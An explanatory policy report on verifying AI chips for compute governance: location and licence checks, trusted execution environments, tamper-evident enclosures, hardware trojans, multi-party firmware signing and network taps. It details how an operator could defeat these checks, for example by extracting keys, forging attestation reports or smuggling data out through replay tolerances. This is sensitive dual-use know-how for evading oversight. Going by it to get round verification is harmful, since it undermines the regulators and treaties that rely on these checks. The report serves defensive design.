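This combination makes errors more harmful. If a damaged undersea cable delays replies from 1,000 compliant chips, a system that only reports locations leaves an official with 1,000 puzzling results to investigate, but one that automatically refuses licences could shut the chips down in the middle of a training run. The issuer should therefore allow time for an appeal or inspection before the old licence expires. Enforcing licences also requires firmware that the owner can't replace. Fleet Intelligence has no such control over the GPU,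 so it couldn't enforce licences in its present form.

### Who is using the chip

Even a chip in the right country with a valid licence could be doing forbidden work. IAPS's 2026 guide separates checks on a chip's location from checks on who uses it and what they use it for. Location checks and licences deal with different parts of the problem from the workload certificates that a TEE can produce:

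| Mechanism | What it can establish | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Delay-based location | The chip's key is within a certain distance of a server | Who is using the chip, and for what |
| Operating licence | The chip can't do more work than the issuer has allowed | Where the chip is, and what work it does |
| Workload certificate | Particular code ran on particular data | Where the chip is, and what else it has done |

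Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues against tracking because a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A GPU in Singapore, for example, might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also says that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, but that claim is harder to maintain now that NVIDIA reports monitoring more than 100,000 of them. Its point about users still holds, because location checks can catch someone who physically moves chips to China but not someone in China who rents them over the internet.

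American export rules have begun to cover such rentals. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires an export licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they are going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each.

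The same rule scrapped an earlier programme that directly rewarded location checks commercially. The programme let foreign data-centre companies obtain general permission to import chips if they could verify that the chips stayed in the approved country. BIS had named delay-based location as one way to verify this, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*.

To enforce the new rule, BIS has to find out who a data centre's customers are and how much computing each one uses. Most of that information is in the cloud company's accounts and contracts. Checking a GPU's location by its response time doesn't identify the customer, because a GPU in Johor Bahru will respond to a landmark server in Singapore just as quickly whether a Malaysian hospital or a Chinese AI company is renting it.

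## How well do the guarantees hold when the owner has the hardware in hand?

Commercial TEEs protect cloud customers mainly from software attacks. The machine's owner usually wants the protection to hold, because customers pay for it.

A Verifier has to guard against the owner, whose staff can switch off the 100,000 accelerators, open them and measure them for as long as they like.

Some other chipmakers' TEEs, like NVIDIA's, are not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. According to Ansari, such attacks are "generally considered out of scope" for confidential computing, the category that includes Intel's and AMD's TEEs. Some companies claim stronger protection. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* cites Vaultody, which looks after digital assets for customers and calls hardware enclaves tamper-proof against physical access.

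In 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the latest TEEs from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The industry usually defines physical attacks as outside the products' scope, but the blog argues that they are exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. A cloud customer can at least rely on the provider's guards and contracts to keep attackers away from the machine, but a Verifier can't, because the guards work for the operator.

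### What a stolen key is worth

An operator that extracts one accelerator's private key can sign false reports until the manufacturer revokes the certificate, and nothing in those reports reveals the theft.

If the Verifier keeps a register of chips, each stolen key lets the operator hide only one accelerator. The operator would need about 4,030 H100s running at full speed for a year to reach its limit of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, so it would have to steal about 4,030 keys. It might need fewer if it attacked the hosts instead. The recorder that signs workload certificates runs on the host, and each host controls eight GPUs, so about 504 host keys would be enough to sign false certificates for all 4,030 GPUs.

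Stealing secrets can take far less effort than hiding a training run. Petrie and Aarne note that breaking into one device might be enough to leak sensitive data, whereas getting around licences might require altering thousands or millions of devices. In their design for encrypted clusters, each accelerator encrypts its outgoing data with one key and shares that key with every receiver. An attacker who breaks into one receiver can read or forge messages from every chip that sends to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a hash of their earlier messages with their private keys. This would expose forgeries, but the attacker could still read the data.

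Some failures affect a whole product line:

| What fails | Devices affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's key | That chip | Revoke its certificate |
| One host's key | A server with eight GPUs | Revoke its certificate |
| Firmware that the maker can update | Every chip with that version | Issue new firmware and raise the minimum version |
| Start-up code in read-only memory | Every chip of that design | Replace the chips |
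| A secret that all the chips share | Every chip that relies on it | Change the secret, if the design allows it |

The difference matters because the cost of breaking into accelerators one at a time grows with the number of chips, while an operator pays only once to find a software flaw that works on every chip. If breaking into one accelerator costs $50,000, an operator that needs 4,030 of them has to spend about $200 million.

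### What survives a break-in

Each of the module's four functions fails in a different way. This table assumes that the operator has full control of one chip and its key:

| Function | What the operator can do | What the Verifier still has |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Answer as that chip from another computer | The identities of all the other chips |
| Attest | Report approved firmware while running something else | Reports that arrived before the break-in |
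| Record | Write false entries and read secrets stored on the chip | Entries whose hashes an outside witness already holds |
| Refuse | Remove the licence check from that chip | Control over licences for all the other chips |

The log holds up best. Suppose the operator breaks in after entry 500, when the latest head the witness has is for entry 480. The first 480 entries are safe, but the operator might delete entries 481 to 500 and blame a power failure, and it can write whatever it wants from entry 501 onwards.

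The Verifier probably won't know that the break-in happened after entry 500. If inspectors found the chip intact on 1 March and opened on 1 September, they have to doubt everything it recorded in between. Frequent inspections shorten this period.

One advantage of licences is that an operator who extracts every secret on the chip still can't issue one, because the chip needs only the issuer's public key to check them. The operator has to alter the chip to remove the check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes making this harder by building thousands of independent "security blocks" into each accelerator. Each block checks licences itself and generates its own nonces, so disabling one gains the attacker very little.

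Ansari estimates that each block has about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks this allowance is too small once each block has circuits to resist outside measurement and interference. The blocks are also spread across the chip with no common barrier around them. FlexHEG's designers can instead concentrate their defences on one enclosure, but all of its security then depends on that enclosure.

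### Detecting an intrusion

A secure enclosure is a physical barrier that shows or senses when someone has broken through it. It can surround a chip, a circuit board, a server or a rack. Banks and governments have used small ones for decades to protect cryptographic processors.

The most common sensor is a *conductive mesh*, a long, thin wire folded back and forth through the walls. The enclosure's electronics continuously measure the mesh's resistance or capacitance (its ability to hold charge). Cutting or disturbing the wire changes the reading, and a large enough change triggers an alarm.

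Temperature makes it hard to decide how large a change in resistance is suspicious. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.39% for each degree Celsius. If an accelerator warms its enclosure by 50 °C, the resistance of a copper mesh rises by almost 20%, so an alarm set at 5% would go off every time a job started. The electronics can reduce this problem by comparing neighbouring wires, which warm up together.

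Another way to detect intrusion is to fill the enclosure with radio waves and measure how they reflect, since an object that enters changes the pattern. O'Gara and colleagues suggest this for AI hardware, but Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that researchers had tested the prototype only with metal probes.

Other sensors can detect radiation, laser light, unusual voltages and sudden changes in temperature. Petrie and Aarne recommend a network of sensors that can each trigger the alarm independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one part.

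These sensors need power even when the operator unplugs the machine, so the enclosure needs a battery. Once the battery runs out, nobody can tell electronically whether the enclosure has stayed closed, so a cautious design would erase its keys just before then. Chips stored for months would need their enclosure batteries charged regularly, or a new enrolment on arrival.

### Keys made from the enclosure

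An enclosure can also protect a key without a battery. No two manufactured objects are exactly alike, and a *physically unclonable function* (PUF) turns tiny differences between them into a secret number. For an enclosure, the differences might be in the electrical properties of the mesh in its walls:

key = H(measurements of the mesh)

When the device starts up, it measures the mesh, rounds off ordinary noise and computes the key from the result. The key does not exist while the power is off. If someone drills through the wall during that time, the measurements change, so the device computes the wrong key and can no longer sign valid reports or decrypt its stored data.

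Petrie and Aarne describe several limits. Computing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop an attack on a running machine, so the enclosure would still need active sensors that respond within milliseconds. The key also passes through ordinary circuits whenever the device uses it, so the designer has to place those circuits where nobody can reach them without first damaging the mesh.

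Losing the enclosure's key doesn't necessarily stop the accelerator. To stop it, the manufacturer could use the key to encrypt something the chip can't work without, such as its firmware. But if every chip needs the same firmware, a single employee of the manufacturer could unlock them all by leaking one unencrypted copy.

### Erasing keys and disabling chips

When the enclosure detects tampering, it should at least erase its secrets. In flexHEG, according to Petrie and colleagues, this means wiping the secret information on both the accelerator and the guarantee processor, including the key that signs claims. The opened chip can no longer pass as an intact one after that, but it can still train models.

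An agreement that restricts future use needs a stronger response, which permanently disables the accelerator before anyone can remove the guarantee. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to do it:

| Method | How it works | Can it be added to existing chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitors | They release stored charge and damage the chip with excess voltage | Yes |
| Antifuses | Thousands or millions of tiny permanent connections form inside the chip and stop it from working | No, they have to be part of the chip's design |
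| Nanothermite | A reactive material on the chip's surface destroys it with heat | Possibly, but this is the most experimental option |

Each of these also gives somebody a way to destroy computers worth billions of dollars. The detector and the destruction circuit should therefore have no network connection, so that a hacker or a foreign government can't trigger them remotely.

### How good are the best enclosures?

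The main public measure is FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. Its physical requirements have four levels:

| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong case, which erases secrets if someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection of an intrusion from any direction, and protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages |

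In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with a level 4 certificate, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. The makers publish little about how their enclosures work, so outsiders can't easily judge how well they would resist an attack by a state.

Level 4 protection can extend beyond small components. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes a company product as the first "cloud-ready server" certified at level 4, under the older version of the standard, and says that nobody can reach its data even with physical access. This is the vendor's description, and a general-purpose server is much easier to enclose than a rack of accelerators.

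O'Gara and colleagues explain that most research on hardware security deals with low-power devices such as smart cards, whereas AI chips draw hundreds of watts and combine several pieces of silicon in one package. Nobody has extensively tested the existing protections on such chips.

A few groups are trying to close this gap. One of them, the company TamperSec, is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a LessWrong post recruiting engineers to design the product's sensor layers and conductive traces, jonathan h says it prevents even nanometre-scale changes to a chip and stops attackers from disabling governance mechanisms. These claims are hard to assess until outside experts have tried to break the enclosure.

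AI companies may also start to demand tamper protection for their own security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which is meant to defend AI systems against the most capable states, calls for contracts that require this protection in accelerators. Buyers would have to ask for it during the design phase, because chipmakers must include it before *tapeout*, when they send the finished design to the factory.

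This demand would help pay for the engineering, but the buyer wants to keep thieves out and will expect to open its own machines. If the owner can authorise an opening or reset the alarm, the enclosure does not constrain the owner. An enclosure used for governance would have to give that authority to the Verifier, or to both parties jointly.

### Getting the heat out

NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. An enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving an opening for tampering, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the high-speed cables between chips have to pass through the enclosure too.

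The barrier can run between the chip and its cooling plate, but it then has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If it added 0.01 °C of warming per watt, a B200 would run 12 °C hotter.

The barrier can instead surround the cooling plate, which means that air or liquid has to pass through it. With water that warms by 10 °C, each chip needs about 1.7 litres a minute, so a server with eight of them needs almost 14. Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to protect the openings:

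- Air could flow through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path inside, while radio sensors watch the foam's shape.
- Liquid could flow through a similar barrier in the pipes.
- Liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

The closed loop seems the easiest to secure, since no coolant crosses the boundary, but the heat exchanger takes up space and makes the cooling less effective.

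### Repairs and false alarms

Accelerators break down often. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) uses data from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. The operator's fleet would have about 48 a day. The same rate gives the number of failures to expect inside an enclosure:

| Accelerators in the enclosure | Failures per year | Chance of a year without one |
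|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 84% |
| 8 | 1.4 | 25% |
| 72 | 12.6 | Almost none |

Operators could fix some of these failures with a restart, without opening the enclosure. But an enclosure around a whole rack can't stay shut for years unless it contains spares. Petrie and Aarne suggest including more accelerators than the operator needs. This works well with NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, where every GPU connects to central switches. It is harder with Google's TPUs, which pass data from neighbour to neighbour, so one dead chip disrupts the routes that other chips use.

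Small enclosures avoid most of this. If a single accelerator fails, the operator can replace the whole sealed unit. The Verifier then has to confirm that the removed unit is broken, or the operator could collect working accelerators by reporting them as failed. For larger enclosures, an inspector could attend the repair, reseal the enclosure and register a new key. With dozens of failures a day, inspectors would probably have to work at the site permanently.

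False alarms are expensive when the response permanently disables the chip. If each of 100,000 single-chip enclosures gave one false alarm every hundred years on average, the operator would lose 1,000 accelerators a year, worth $30 million at $30,000 each. If the alarm only erased keys, the operator could have the same chips inspected and enrolled again.

Frequent failures also make missing heartbeats harder to interpret. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests contacting every important part of the hardware every few seconds, which would leave very little time to alter anything unnoticed. But an operator that secretly altered 4,030 accelerators over a year would add only about 11 a day to the 48 that normally stop responding. A Verifier that knew the normal rate precisely would notice the increase, but the operator could blame a bad batch, so inspectors would need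 to examine the unresponsive accelerators.

### Tamper evidence and random inspection

Much of this engineering is unnecessary if the Verifier only needs to find out about tampering afterwards.

| | Tamper-evident | Tamper-responsive |
|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | At the next inspection | Within milliseconds |
| Battery | Usually unnecessary | Necessary |
| Result of a false alarm | An investigation | Lost keys or a dead chip |
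| Against an owner that hides its cheating | Effective with random inspections | Effective |
| Against an owner that cheats openly | Ineffective | Effective only if each chip is slow or expensive to break |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data-centre accelerators would take two to ten person-years, and that the methods could be deployed in one to three years. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and round-the-clock cameras, and most data centres have cameras too.

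Seals are imperfect, and experts have reportedly defeated some from the Cold War. But a Verifier that inspects chips at random doesn't need perfect seals. To reach its limit in a year, the operator has to tamper with about 4,030 of its 100,000 accelerators. The number of random inspections that gives a 90% chance of finding at least one depends on how often an inspector recognises a tampered chip:

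| Chance of recognising a tampered chip | Inspections needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 57 |
| 50% | 114 |
| 10% | 571 |

Even if a seal fails nine times out of ten, the Verifier needs fewer than 600 inspections, which Shavit estimates a single inspector could handle. The calculation assumes the seals fail independently. If the operator learns how to open and restore one type of seal perfectly, no number of inspections will reveal the tampering. Mixing different seals with cameras and electronic checks therefore helps more than inspecting more chips. Baker and colleagues similarly propose protection inside the chips as well as around the servers.

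Some designs rely on the hardware even less. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that doesn't rely on seals, PUFs or signing keys alone. Inspectors check that devices are correctly installed and wired, but don't examine the silicon. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a more intrusive regime, in which inspectors initially have continuous physical access to the chips, and tamper-proof cameras and outside measurements monitor the work. Hardware the Verifier can't check stays switched off, and the Verifier continuously confirms this.

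The case for tamper evidence also depends on how many people would have to keep the tampering secret. In a company, a few trusted employees might alter a small number of chips and report them as lost. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees, as one of the largest known corporate deceptions of this kind. They expect a state could use hundreds of specialists, for whom secrecy is part of the job. Foreign intelligence services would be looking for them, but a Verifier should expect fewer whistleblowers than in a company.

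The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor precedent for discouraging cheating without perfect verification, although Petrie and Aarne cite it as one. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme until the early 1990s.

### An owner that breaks the agreement openly

Random inspection can't deter an adversary willing to break the rules openly. A state might expel the inspectors, cut the seals and run all its chips. The Verifier would know at once, but with 100,000 H100s the state could reach the 1.27 × 10²⁶ limit in about 15 days at full speed.

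Tamper-responsive enclosures would force the state to defeat the protection on each chip separately. Even if it knew how, the work would take time. The table assumes that every attempt succeeds and that each chip starts training at full speed on the day it is freed:

| Chips freed per day | Days until the limit |
|---|---|
| All 100,000 at once | 15 |
| 1,000 | 54 |
| 100 | 171 |
| 10 | 542 |

If half the attempts destroyed the chip, 100 attempts a day would take 242 days and use up 24,200 accelerators. An enclosure that a state can break may therefore still give other governments months to respond, though whether they could do anything useful in that time would depend on politics.

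The delay disappears if the state finds a flaw it can exploit on every chip through software. Petrie and Aarne think a state in open breach might assign thousands of experts to look for one. They also believe states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

### Three tiers of adversary

Ansari argues that policymakers should stop treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property and decide which attackers they need to stop:

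| Tier | Adversary | Most realistic threat | Suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies avoiding costs or reporting rules | Modified firmware and disguised workloads | Cheating costs more than complying |
| 2 | Well-resourced groups in permissive countries | Physical attacks on selected chips | Cheating costs more than complying |
| 3 | States with specialised semiconductor laboratories | Compromised supply chains, and physical attacks on a small number of chips | Tampering leaves evidence |

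Ansari thinks existing techniques, such as signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot, are adequate in principle for the first tier. For states, Ansari proposes the standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can't physically prevent a country from diverting nuclear material but have a good chance of detecting the diversion.

This argument relies heavily on the claim that physical attacks don't scale. Ansari calls it economically implausible for even a very capable state to alter thousands of chips one by one. But if each alteration cost $100,000, altering the 4,030 chips needed for a year-long run would cost about $400 million, which a major power could afford if it expected a decisive advantage. Slow work, a shortage of specialised equipment and a high rate of ruined chips are probably bigger obstacles than money.

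The tiers also rank adversaries only by ability, not by whether they care about being caught. Seals won't deter a second-tier smuggler, but random inspections may deter a state that values its treaty, even if it has the best laboratories in the world. The exception is a state that helped make the chips and could plant a flaw it can exploit without opening any of them.

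## Can rival parties trust the same module?

Even a perfect enclosure gives no protection against a flaw built into the module before it was sealed. Petrie and Aarne's design goals for flexHEG therefore exclude backdoors for secret surveillance or control, which would harm the Prover, and deliberate weaknesses that let insiders evade the rules, which would harm the Verifier.

### Whom each side has to trust

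Four parties could betray either side:

| Party | What the Verifier fears | What the Prover fears |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | A hidden way around the rules | A hidden way to spy on the chip or disable it |
| Factory | Copied keys that can sign false reports | An altered circuit that leaks data |
| Holder of the firmware-signing key | Approved firmware that skips the logging | Approved firmware that contains a kill switch |
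| Operator of the verification service | A pass for a chip that should fail | A fail for an honest chip, or a secret record of its location |

These fears are modest within one country. If an American regulator checks a domestic company's NVIDIA chips, American courts can order NVIDIA to produce documents and can punish it for lying. NVIDIA may favor its customer over the regulator, but it would risk a great deal by helping the customer cheat.

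Between rival states, the answer depends on whose chips they are. With NVIDIA's chips, it looks like this:

| Verifier | Prover | Who has reason to distrust the maker |
|---|---|---|
| American regulator | American company | Neither, very much |
| United States | Chinese operator | The Prover |
| China | American operator | The Verifier |

A treaty would probably let each state inspect the other, so China would have both worries. It could use Huawei chips in its own data centres, but the United States would then have to rely on keys and firmware from a Chinese company.

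The verification service is the easiest of the four to replace, because a Verifier can check the evidence with its own software. Replacing the factory is much harder because few companies can make advanced chips.

### China and the H20

China raised these fears publicly on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export rules (Tang 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). Washington had lifted a ban on H20 sales about two weeks earlier.

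According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator's two reasons were that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and that unnamed American experts had said NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. Neither reason shows that the H20 had a backdoor, because the lawmakers' bill had not passed and a company can develop a technology without putting it in a particular product.

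NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that any of the company's chips have such features and argues that none should. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found serious flaws in the system, and the government's access made users distrust it.

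The Clipper chip is a good argument against giving one government a private way in, but a weaker one against attestation, because the owner can see the request and the chip's reply. NVIDIA makes a similar distinction when it supports monitoring software that customers know about and control, which would include Fleet Intelligence.

Beijing has no good way to check the denial, though. NVIDIA's firmware is closed, and NVIDIA holds the key that signs it. Even if the current firmware is clean, NVIDIA could later sign a version with a kill switch, and the chips would accept it. An owner could refuse the update but would then miss security fixes, and refusing would violate any treaty that required up-to-date firmware. Security specialists told TRT World that engineers can build location checks without weakening a chip, but a foreign buyer still has to trust that the maker added nothing else.

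The suspicion affected sales even though there was no public proof for it. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Beijing also wants its own chip industry to grow, so security may not have been the only motive.

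### Open designs

Publishing the module's design would remove some of the secrecy. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open source, so American and Chinese engineers can search the same code for backdoors. Petrie and Aarne point out that a small guarantee processor is easier to publish than a whole accelerator, because publishing it need not reveal the accelerator's trade secrets.

However, a clean design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Caliptra is also only one block of a larger chip. If the rest of the chip is closed, the chipmaker could add a circuit that starts firmware without Caliptra measuring it. OpenTitan can be a separate chip, but it depends on other components for information about what the accelerator is running.

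Both sides also need to trust the keys embedded in the chip. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from the blockchain research company Flashbots, discusses whether inspecting the chip can show that they are trustworthy. Inspection can't rule out that someone kept a copy, because a copied key looks the same as any other. A chip that generates its own secret avoids this problem, but both sides then have to trust its random number generator. If the generator had only a million possible outputs, whoever designed it could try them all.

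### Taking chips apart

Inspectors can compare a chip with its published design by grinding the chip down and photographing its circuits with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so they can examine only a sample. If the factory altered every chip, one good inspection could reveal it. If it altered one in a hundred, the inspectors would need 230 randomly chosen chips for a 90% chance of including an altered one. That many H100s would cost $6.9 million, so checking small separate modules this way would be much cheaper.

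A large sample is useless if the alteration doesn't show up in the images. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) studied how often this could happen. Engineers build chips largely from *standard cells*, ready-made circuits that each do one simple logical operation. The researchers searched published images of four chips, made with processes from 90 to 28 nanometres, for cells that look alike but do different things.

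They found such cells in all four chips. Most were pairs that give opposite outputs, and the 28-nanometre chip was markedly more vulnerable than the others. They combined many images of each type of cell to remove noise, and concluded that the problem lies mainly in the cells rather than in blurry images. They then used lookalike cells to design a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor. Inspectors would not see the backdoor in images of this kind. OpenTitan also uses Ibex, so publishing a design does not prevent this attack.

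Dorschel and colleagues recommend identifying the lookalike cells and leaving them out of security-critical designs, which should barely increase the designs' size or reduce their speed. This would work well for a small module. But their study covers only swaps between standard cells. A factory could also change the chemical treatment of individual transistors, which ordinary images may not show. The researchers accept that there is no practical defence against a factory that can do anything it likes.

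*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check chip manufacturing and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. Each one leaves some stage uncovered. For example, photographing the transistors at the factory would not reveal a later swap. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the attacks considered in the survey include malicious circuit designs bought from other companies, altered transistors, and a different piece of silicon placed in the finished package. No software update can repair any of these.

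Ilhan and colleagues therefore propose several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips. Neutral organisations would help carry out the checks, but two rival states would still have to agree on which organisations are neutral.

### Reconfigurable chips and voting

The two sides could also make sabotage by the factory harder by using a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user sets after manufacture by loading a configuration file. The factory doesn't know where on the chip the user will put the secret key, so it can't easily design a backdoor to reach the key. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving different chips different configurations that do the same thing, which would make many built-in backdoors impractical. They add that an FPGA's regular layout may be easier to inspect.

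Some parts of an FPGA are fixed, including its input and output connections and the circuit that loads the configuration. A backdoor in the loading circuit could replace the whole design. The Verifier also still needs some form of attestation to prove which configuration the chip has loaded.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, giving them the same instructions and letting them vote. If two votes decide, one compromised processor can neither approve a forbidden job nor block a permitted one. With only two processors, one from each rival state, the designers would have to choose what happens when the two votes differ. Stopping the accelerator would let either state sabotage the other's computers, while keeping it running would let either state help its own operators cheat.

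Voting doesn't protect secrets, because all three processors see the same data and any one of them could leak it. Voting also requires the manufacturers to be independent. If all three used TSMC to make their chips, one saboteur there might alter all three processors. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, examines what adversaries could do together at different stages of production.

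### Updates that need three signatures out of five

Anyone who can sign firmware without others' approval can undo all these precautions with one update. Petrie and Aarne want the hardware to accept an update only if enough members of an agreed group have approved it. This requirement matters most between states, where they expect flexHEG to have its most distinctive advantages (Aarne and Petrie, 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*).

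Suppose the group consists of the United States, China, an American chipmaker, a neutral state and an international agency, and any three can approve an update. The module stores all five public keys. An update then works as follows:

1. Each member compiles the published source code and checks that the result matches the proposed firmware.
2. Members that approve sign the version number and the hash of the firmware.
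3. The module counts valid signatures from different keys.
4. If there are at least three, and the version number is higher than its monotonic counter, the module installs the update.

Three is a compromise between the risks of theft and loss. The table is based on each key having a 5% chance of being stolen each year and a separate 5% chance of being lost.

| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves can forge an update | Chance that nobody can approve one |
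|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

These figures treat the keys as independent, which is optimistic. The American government might be able to compel the American chipmaker to sign.

Four of the ten possible groups of three leave out China. The United States and the chipmaker would need only one more signature to install firmware that China opposed. The module could instead require signatures from both rivals and any one other member, which leaves three possible groups. But each rival could then block urgent security fixes, and a state that had found a flaw it could exploit would have a good reason to do so.

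Petrie and Aarne allow different rules for different types of update. For instance, any three members could approve a security fix, while a new restriction would need both rivals to approve it. Somebody could disguise a restriction as a fix, so members should have time to read the code before the module installs it. Changes to the list of signers should need the broadest approval, because otherwise three members could vote to remove the other two.

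### When the cryptography gets old

Updates can't replace a signature algorithm in a chip's read-only start-up code, so that algorithm has to stay secure for as long as the chip is in use. Most attestation now uses elliptic-curve signatures, which a large enough quantum computer could forge. Petrie and Aarne would ideally use quantum-resistant signatures for updates and certificates.

Researchers have had less time to find weaknesses in newer algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a quantum-resistant signature scheme that was a candidate for an American standard. Anthropic's researchers found the attack using the Claude Mythos Preview model. They also found a new attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher, that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the full version.

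Neither result affects the algorithms that attestation uses. HAWK was not in use, and the links in confidential computing use full AES. But a chipmaker that had already put HAWK in read-only memory would not have been able to replace it through an update.

A state that finds a weakness might also keep it secret. If the United States knew how to forge a shared module's signatures and China did not, the United States could fake attestation reports, and China would have no reason to doubt them.

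Even with full disclosure, states might disagree about whether to replace an algorithm. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack, like the one on HAWK, is very easy to check. Anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. A small speed-up, like the one against AES, is much harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts must still check that it proves the right statement.

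A cautious designer could put two unrelated signature algorithms in read-only memory and require both signatures, so an attacker would have to break both. Start-up would take longer and the signatures would need more space, but neither matters much on an accelerator. Before the hash function used in an old log becomes unsafe, the Verifier should have the whole log hashed again with a newer function and keep the new head.

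### Checking the cables instead of the chips

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues avoid the problem of a shared module by using no processor that both sides have to trust. They would put a gateway device on every data link between a data centre and the outside world. *Verification for International AI Governance* had earlier proposed a similar "digital perimeter" around a cluster. The gateway works in four steps:

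1. A component called a *warden* overwrites the parts of each data packet in which the operator could hide a message, such as port numbers and padding. It also sends the packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a message too.
2. A processor that the Verifier relies on hashes the contents of each group of packets.
3. The Verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator stores the data.
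4. Later, the Verifier picks some of the hashes. The operator sends the matching prompts and answers to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it gives the same hash.

The fibre that carries the hashes to the Verifier passes through an *optical splitter*, a passive component that sends some of the light down a second fibre. The operator uses this copy to recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The Verifier uses its own splitters to check the warden's work. Other passive components let light through in only one direction, so neither side can use its copy to interfere with the original.

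The warden also needs random numbers that neither side can choose. Each side picks a number and sends the other a hash of it. Once both hashes have arrived, the two sides reveal their numbers and combine them with XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. If the operator picked 1011 and the Verifier picked 0110, the warden uses 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits to its number before seeing the other's. In practice the numbers would be much longer, so that neither side could guess the other's from its hash.

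### What the taps cost and catch

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a data centre with 100,000 Hopper GPUs, as many as in the operator's fleet, all answering users' requests at full capacity. The operator would have to keep up to 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes each token is sent in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting. Nobody has yet built the full device, but the researchers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

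Hashing each token separately would also be unsafe for the operator. A model has only about 200,000 possible tokens, so the Verifier could hash them all and look up the token behind each hash. Hashing 100 packets together removes this danger and greatly reduces the number of hashes.

If a fraction *m* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random challenges find at least one is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*.

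With 3,200 challenges, the Verifier has a 96% chance of detecting misreporting in 0.1% of the records, however much data the cluster sends.

A stolen or forbidden model takes up far less than 0.1% of the 1,260 petabytes. A trillion 16-bit weights take up 2 terabytes, or 0.00016%. If the operator hid them in false records, 3,200 challenges would have about a 0.5% chance of finding one. The Verifier would need about 1.45 million challenges a year for a 90% chance. This may still be feasible. If each challenge covered 150 tokens, the facility would have to reproduce about as many tokens in a year as the whole cluster generates in one second, though it would also have to process the prompts.

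The design depends on several assumptions:

- *No other way out.* Inspectors have to make sure that the building contains no hidden cables or radios, and that nobody is sending signals through the power lines.
- *Exact replay.* If the facility tolerates small differences, the operator can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits per token, enough for 100,000 GPUs to smuggle out the 2-terabyte model in about nine days.
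- *Mostly ordinary answers.* The estimates are for a data centre that serves a language model to customers. Other kinds of traffic might be harder to replay.

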